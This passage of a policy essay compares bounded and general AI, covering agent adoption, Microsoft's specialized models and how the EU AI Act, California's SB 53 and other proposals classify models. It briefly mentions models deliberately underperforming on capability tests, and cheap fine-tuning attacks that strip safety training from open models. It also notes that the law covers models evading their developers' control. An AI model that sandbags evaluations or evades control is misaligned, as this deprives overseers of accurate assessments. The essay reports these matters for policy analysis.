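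However, he defines action broadly enough to include a network's "attention", the mechanism by which it concentrates on the relevant parts of its input. A system can do that inside a sealed computer, where it can also choose which version of a program to test next. His argument about intelligence is therefore a problem for systems that can't make any choices, but it doesn't show that a capable system needs a bank account or the open internet. The economic argument is a greater threat to autonomy bounds, because customers pay for effects on the outside world.

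### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he disagrees about where their intelligence comes from. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed set of data.

He compares GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to a forklift with a small adapter. The forklift is the network that learned to predict text, which he estimates took 99.9% of the computation. The adapter is the further training that made it a chatbot. On this view, tools and agents specialize more than they compete, and both rely mainly on large predictive models.

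If Barak is right, developers can get most of the intelligence without training an agent, which is encouraging for projects such as Scientist AI. But his view also suggests that the bound would be cheap to remove. If a model cost $100 million to train and the adapter accounted for 0.1% of that, anyone who had the model could turn it into an agent for about $100,000. His estimate is for a model from 2022, though. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results, so the adapter is probably larger now.

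An essay on Windows on Theory, Barak's blog, challenges the economic argument. It imagines a company with a human chief executive and AI advisers competing against a company run entirely by AI. Greater intelligence helps much more in some jobs than in others, and the essay puts chess at one extreme and teaching kindergarten at the other. If running a company is more like teaching kindergarten, keeping the human executive might be only a small disadvantage. But a firm that trades shares in microseconds can't wait for human approval.

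### From chatbots to agents, 2023 to 2026

Karnofsky expected tools to be the default form of AGI. In 2023, this seemed to describe language models reasonably well, since most people used them as chatbots. Developers then set out to turn them into agents. *If Anyone Builds It* collects some of their statements from 2025. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft's developer conference focused on "the age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that can learn a task after a user demonstrates it once.

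*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Developers released 24 of them, or gave them major new agentic features, in 2024 and 2025. The index describes autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes.

| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
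| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1–3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1–2 while a customer designs them, often 3–5 once running |

A business agent may start work because an email has arrived, with no person involved. The same product can also operate at very different levels of autonomy. ChatGPT's agent may answer a question in one message and use a website on the user's behalf in the next, so users may not expect a request to have consequences outside the chat.

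These figures don't show what share of AI products are agents, because the index included only products with at least level 2 autonomy. Use of agents also lagged behind supply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, but described their use of agents as still early.

Even so, the trend supports Branwen's economic argument. Companies could have kept selling chatbots, but they invested heavily in agents because they expected customers to pay for them. The evidence on his other argument is less clear. According to Staufer and colleagues, nearly all of the agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which also power chatbots. This fits Barak's forklift analogy, with tools and permissions as a new adapter. But developers also trained these models with reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much of their ability came from prediction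 and how much from acting.

The shift to agents shows that developers have strong incentives to add autonomy, but not that every limit will disappear. When the index was compiled, ChatGPT's agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying for an order, while Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, did not. Business agents tended to have a narrower range of permitted actions than the others, which suggests that some customers will pay for a limited agent. Bagiński's proposed systems are also agents, but in narrow fields, so the last three years are much stronger evidence against Karnofsky's tools than against bounded AI in general. The index left out agents built for a single field, so it doesn't show how well they sell.

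The study by Staufer and colleagues also provides little evidence about how safe the agents are. It found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, while four ran autonomously with no such documented option. The developers of 25 had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. They may have run tests and kept the results private, but a customer choosing between two agents couldn't have known which had the better safeguards. A company that spent money on stronger limits would therefore have had trouble getting credit for them.

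### Skill caps and weaker models

Aguirre would also allow general systems at human level, but not above it. Progress won't stop there by itself. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. Somebody therefore has to impose the cap and choose what to measure. They could test skills, but a system's abilities are usually uneven. Computation is easier to measure, so a developer might limit how much is used in training.

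Microsoft operated under a limit of this kind for years. Its agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, measured by computation (Fortune, 2025). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. A new agreement removed the limit in 2025, and Suleyman announced a superintelligence team soon afterward. The limit was part of a commercial deal, not a safety measure, but its removal suggests that companies will drop limits they consider a handicap.

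A limit on computation also gets weaker as training methods improve. In October 2026, Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had trained a better base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a quarter of the computation. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* notes that the comparison comes from Microsoft's internal tests. If the comparison is accurate, a cap set at half the computation OpenAI used for its model would have blocked that model and allowed Microsoft's better one.

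Price gives customers a more ordinary reason to accept less skill. Suppose an office makes 1,000 requests a day. The strongest model costs $1 per request, while a weaker one costs 5 cents and can handle 900 of the requests. Using the strongest model for everything costs $1,000 a day. Using it only for the 100 requests the weaker model can't handle costs $145 a day (900 × $0.05 + 100 × $1).

By using weaker models where they suffice, the office has saved 85% and given its most capable system only a tenth of the work. That system has fewer chances to do something harmful, but it is no safer in itself. Its developer could still lose control of it, a thief could still steal it, and it still handles the difficult requests, whose answers people are least able to check.

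### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has made the most prominent commercial commitment to bounded AI. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes a plan for very advanced systems that work on particular problems, tend to be specific to one domain and have real limits on their autonomy. Suleyman expects these systems to provide "almost all the benefits of AI" while avoiding the most extreme risks, a view close to Bagiński's conjecture. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he says that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission".

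Suleyman's main evidence is MAI-DxO, a system for medical diagnosis. Microsoft tested it on difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it diagnosed 85% of them correctly. Suleyman says doctors reach about 20% at most. These are the company's own figures, and published cases are much tidier than those doctors see in practice. MAI-DxO is also an "orchestrator", software that directs other models, so the product can be limited to medicine even if the models inside it aren't.

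Besides medicine, the applications he described were clean energy and an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, work and cope with daily life. Such a companion would need broad knowledge and a good understanding of human psychology, which is one of the abilities Bagiński would forbid his laboratory assistant to have.

A year later, Microsoft has delivered much, but not quite what the announcement described. In August, Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5* that the superintelligence team was building its own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries, with self-sufficiency as a long-term mission. In September, the company opened a public consultation, *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026), on a code of conduct for its models. In November, it released a set of specialized models at its Ignite conference.

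The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* lists models for coding, cybersecurity, images and speech, but none for medicine or energy. Microsoft says MAI Code 2 achieves 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the cost, and that its security model beats GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark for less than 2% of the cost per task. These claims rest on selected benchmarks, and promotional discounts may account for some of the price difference. If the claims are even roughly right, specialized systems can compete with general ones in some markets.

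It is less clear that these specialized systems are safer. According to The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity* (2026), Suleyman told Reuters that building for separate domains keeps costs low, and he named alignment as his top priority. But limiting a model to cybersecurity does little to prevent its misuse there. Microsoft is offering its security model only to a limited group of customers, so the protection comes from restricting access, not from the model's narrowness.

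Microsoft also plans to license its models' weights to customers who want to adapt them. That may be safer than publishing the weights, but each customer could retrain a model and weaken any limits Microsoft had built into it. The company is also working on a general-purpose frontier model, which The Indian Express describes as able to carry out a broader range of tasks. Microsoft is therefore pursuing both specialized and general AI, and its customers may want both.

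Suleyman acknowledged this difficulty when he announced the program, writing that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and that dealing with them will take coordination among companies and governments. Microsoft's control over which customers get its security model does not extend to what a competitor does with a similar one.

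## How laws and proposals draw the line

A law that regulates "general" AI and exempts "bounded" AI has to distinguish them by something measurable. A company needs to know whether the law will cover its model before it spends money on training, and a regulator has to be able to check the answer.

Lawmakers and researchers have used or proposed four measures to draw the line. The first is training computation, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The second is breadth of tasks, which is closer to generality, but there is no agreed list of tasks to test. The third is autonomy, which depends on a system's tools and permissions as well as on the model. The fourth is field of use, which separates a model that designs viruses from one that forecasts rain, but someone has to decide which fields are dangerous.

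Computation is the easiest of these criteria to measure but the least informative about what a model can do. The European Union and California both rely on it heavily, combined with breadth of tasks.

### The European test of generality

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition applies however a company brings the model to market, but it excludes models still in research or development.

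The Act doesn't specify how much generality is significant. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- Its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, which is typical for a model with a billion weights and a large amount of data.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or it can generate images or video from text.

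The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

The two conditions are only a guide. A model that meets them isn't general-purpose if it can do only a few things, and a model that doesn't meet them may still qualify if it is unusually general. The Commission gives examples of narrow models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. One transcribes speech and meets both conditions, but it falls outside the definition if transcription is all it does well. Others, which play chess or model the weather, fail the second condition because they produce no language, images or video from text.

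Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on its abilities, not the job its owner gives it. The insurance chatbot in the first section would therefore still run on a general-purpose model.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the AI Act means.

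### Systemic risk, and which bounds count

The AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which arises from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

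A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but the outcome depends heavily on the kind of bound. The Commission won't exempt a model because its developer has added safeguards or plans to add them. A filter that blocks questions about weapons can help the developer meet its duty to reduce risk, but it doesn't remove that duty.

The Commission will consider evidence that the model itself is less capable than the most advanced ones, including how the developer selected its training data. A limit on a model's skill might therefore take it out of the category, but a limit on its domain probably wouldn't, because a model that can't answer questions about viruses can still match the best models at programming and reasoning.

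### California's frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers fewer models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the act defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. A model counts as a foundation model if its developer trained it on broad data and designed it to produce general output, and if people can adapt it to many different tasks. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says the count includes computation for later fine-tuning.

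The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These duties include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Before the bill passed, lawmakers narrowed it by excluding foundation models below the computation threshold, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

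The two laws use computation differently. In Europe, it is evidence of generality, which other evidence can outweigh. California's law covers only general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a general model just below that threshold is outside the law however capable it is.

The two definitions also differ on generality, with Europe's based on the generality a model displays and California's on what the developer designed the model for. A company that set out to build a specialized model but ended up with one that was good at many other things would have a better argument for exemption in California than in Europe.

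The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also addresses combined systems. It includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If a general assistant operates a biological design tool for someone who couldn't have used it alone, whether the resulting risk counts could depend on how much of the work the assistant did.

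### A biological model that cannot converse

Suppose a company trains a model on DNA and protein sequences from thousands of species, using 10²⁴ FLOP. The model designs new sequences as well as an expert, but it can't answer questions in English. As with other biological tools, the main danger is that someone might misuse its designs.

In Europe, the model exceeds the first threshold but doesn't meet the second condition, because it generates biological sequences. None of the Commission's examples is a biological model. The closest is the weather model, which suggests that the company's model isn't general-purpose either.

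A biology model might still meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. It might predict the shapes of proteins, design enzymes and estimate the effects of mutations. These could count as distinct tasks, since the definition doesn't require tasks to come from different fields. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues, as its title indicates, that one biological model qualifies.

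If the company's model isn't general-purpose, none of the duties described above apply. The model can't be in the systemic-risk category either, because that category contains only general-purpose models. The Commission couldn't designate it even if the company had used 10²⁶ FLOP to train it and it were more dangerous than any chatbot.

California's law doesn't cover the model either. The model was trained with a hundredth of the threshold number of operations, and even a version trained with 10²⁷ operations, which is above the threshold, would probably not count as "designed for generality of output".

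Other laws may still apply. The Commission's guidelines interpret only the AI Act, so they don't affect liability law. A product built on the model might also fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. In the United States, the new rules on ordering synthetic DNA could affect a customer who wants to make one of the model's designs. These laws apply when someone sells a product, orders DNA or causes harm, which may be long after the company has released the model.

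### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre proposes regulation based on his scheme of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The duties increase with the number of these properties in which a system is strong:

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
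| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

He would also hold developers of tier 3 systems strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing an approved auditor or agency that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This would give companies a financial reason to build bounded systems even before a regulator had worked out detailed standards.

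The biological model would be in tier 1 because it is highly skilled but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre recognizes that tier 1 is too lenient for an expert virology system, which he would probably put in a higher tier. He mentions that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, gave biological capabilities some special treatment of this kind.

His definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people "can easily" make autonomous. That prevents a developer from qualifying for a lower tier by selling an agent without its tools. But it may also leave few general models in tier 2. In early 2025, he listed GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy. Companies have since turned such models into agents, so an expert-level chatbot might belong in tier 3 whatever its developer intended.

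### Exempting narrow AI from a treaty

The tier 4 prohibition would need an international agreement, since a company could avoid a national ban by moving its training abroad. Anyone drafting such an agreement, as MIRI researchers did in 2025, has to decide how to treat narrow AI. An exemption is attractive because medicine and engineering could keep their specialized tools.

At present, a high cap on computation would affect very few of those tools. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4. An exemption would matter more if the cap were much lower or if specialized models became much larger.

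An exemption for narrow AI would also make the agreement harder to verify. Under Aguirre's plan, chips would report how much computation they had performed, so inspectors wouldn't need to see anyone's data or models. With the exemption, a government could claim that an enormous training run was for predicting the weather. Other governments would then have to inspect the data or the finished model, which a country worried about espionage might not allow.

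### Scoring autonomy and field separately

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) is mainly about who may use a model, not what its developer must do. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone may download its models. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and monitoring that increase with capability. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organizations may use, with every use recorded.

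A regulator would give each system a separate tier for its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its purpose and safety record (*S*). The highest of the four decides:

tier = max(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*)

The biological model might score 2 for capability and 1 for autonomy. But Toh and Jain consider biological design a highly consequential field, so a regulator could give the model a 3 for its field and put it in tier 3. A low score on one measure can't offset a high score on another. The developer's description can't lower the tier either, so calling a powerful model "educational" wouldn't make it available to everyone.

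| Rule | Treatment of the biological model | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not general-purpose | None of those for general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | Not a frontier model | None |
| Aguirre | Tier 1, or higher if it is expert in virology | Possibly a safety case before deployment |
| Toh and Jain | Tier 2 or 3, depending on the score for its field | Registered users, or vetted organizations only |

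Taking the maximum catches the biological model but also gives some strange results. Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in at least tier 3. Read literally, that rule includes a robotic lawn mower, which Aguirre would presumably put in tier 1. Toh and Jain also don't specify most of the boundaries between scores, so two regulators could apply the formula correctly and reach different answers. They would leave AI safety institutes and an international standards body to set those boundaries.

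### Bounds that change after classification

Someone may change a model after a regulator has classified it correctly. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about modified versions. Filtering material out of the training data has a more lasting effect, but a model can still learn that material later.

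European law lets a company modify another company's model a great deal before it takes on legal duties for the result. In principle, it becomes responsible if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission uses a threshold of one-third, comparing the computation used for the modification with the computation used to train the original model.

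The one-third threshold is high compared with the computation used in the filtering experiments. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them further on about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. For a model of fixed size, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so this attack used about 0.05% of the original computation. Someone could train on about 600 times as much text without reaching the threshold.

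The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It could still decide that a small amount of fine-tuning had caused a significant change, which a company relying on the numerical guide wouldn't expect.

Adding tools can remove most of the limits on a system's autonomy without changing the model's training FLOP count. A rule about autonomy therefore has to apply to the whole system, and compliance has to be checked again when the system's permissions change.

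### Why lawmakers still use computation

Computation is a particularly poor proxy for narrow but dangerous skill. A small biological model may be more useful to an attacker than a chess program that took a thousand times as much computation to train. The proxy also gets worse with time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of language models, then after two and a half years a developer could match a model at California's threshold with a tenth of the computation:

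2.5^2.5 ≈ 10

The Commission considers computation an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, but the most suitable one for now. Developers have to reserve chips before a large training run, so they can estimate how much computation it will use and know in advance which rules will apply. Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative, but they can't be run until a model exists, and a capable model might deliberately underperform on them. With a simple numerical threshold, a small company also doesn't have to pay to prove that its model isn't general.

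How precise a rule needs to be depends on what it does. Aguirre wants definitions to be as precise as possible for anything governments prohibit, but accepts gray areas for systems they only manage. If a threshold only decides which developers must answer further questions, including too many models does limited harm, because a developer can show that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests. The European rules allow for this, but they have no equivalent procedure for a narrow model that is more dangerous than expected.

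Toh and Jain would still use computation to set the minimum scrutiny a model gets, so a large model would automatically get some and a small one could get more because of its abilities or field. A legislature could do something similar by adding a short list of dangerous fields to an existing computation threshold. This would cover the biological model, but also a similar model at a university vaccine laboratory, which might have three researchers and no compliance department.
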